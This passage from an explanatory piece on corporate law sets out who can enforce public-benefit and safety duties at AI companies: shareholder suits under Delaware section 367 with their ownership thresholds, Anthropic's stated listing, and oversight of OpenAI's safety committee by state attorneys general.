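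Only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over the balance. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, together, at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, either 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a private company worth $500 billion, 2 percent would cost $10 billion. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 lowered its threshold to $2 million, which is within reach of many investment funds and some wealthy individuals. They may not want to sue, though, since they would be asking a court to make the company put less weight on their own profits.

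Public benefit status probably helps cautious directors more than it restrains reckless ones. If Anthropic's board held back a profitable model because it might help terrorists, and shareholders complained about the lost revenue, the directors could cite a statute that expressly requires them to consider the public. An ordinary board could defend the same decision, but it would have to argue that protecting the public served the company's long-term value.

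State attorneys general can also enforce these duties at OpenAI, without owning shares, because they supervise charities and a charitable nonprofit controls the company. If the nonprofit's directors let the safety committee lapse, or the operating company ignored the committee's decisions, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could rely on the commitments OpenAI made to them in 2025. They act for the public and would not have to show that OpenAI had lost any money.
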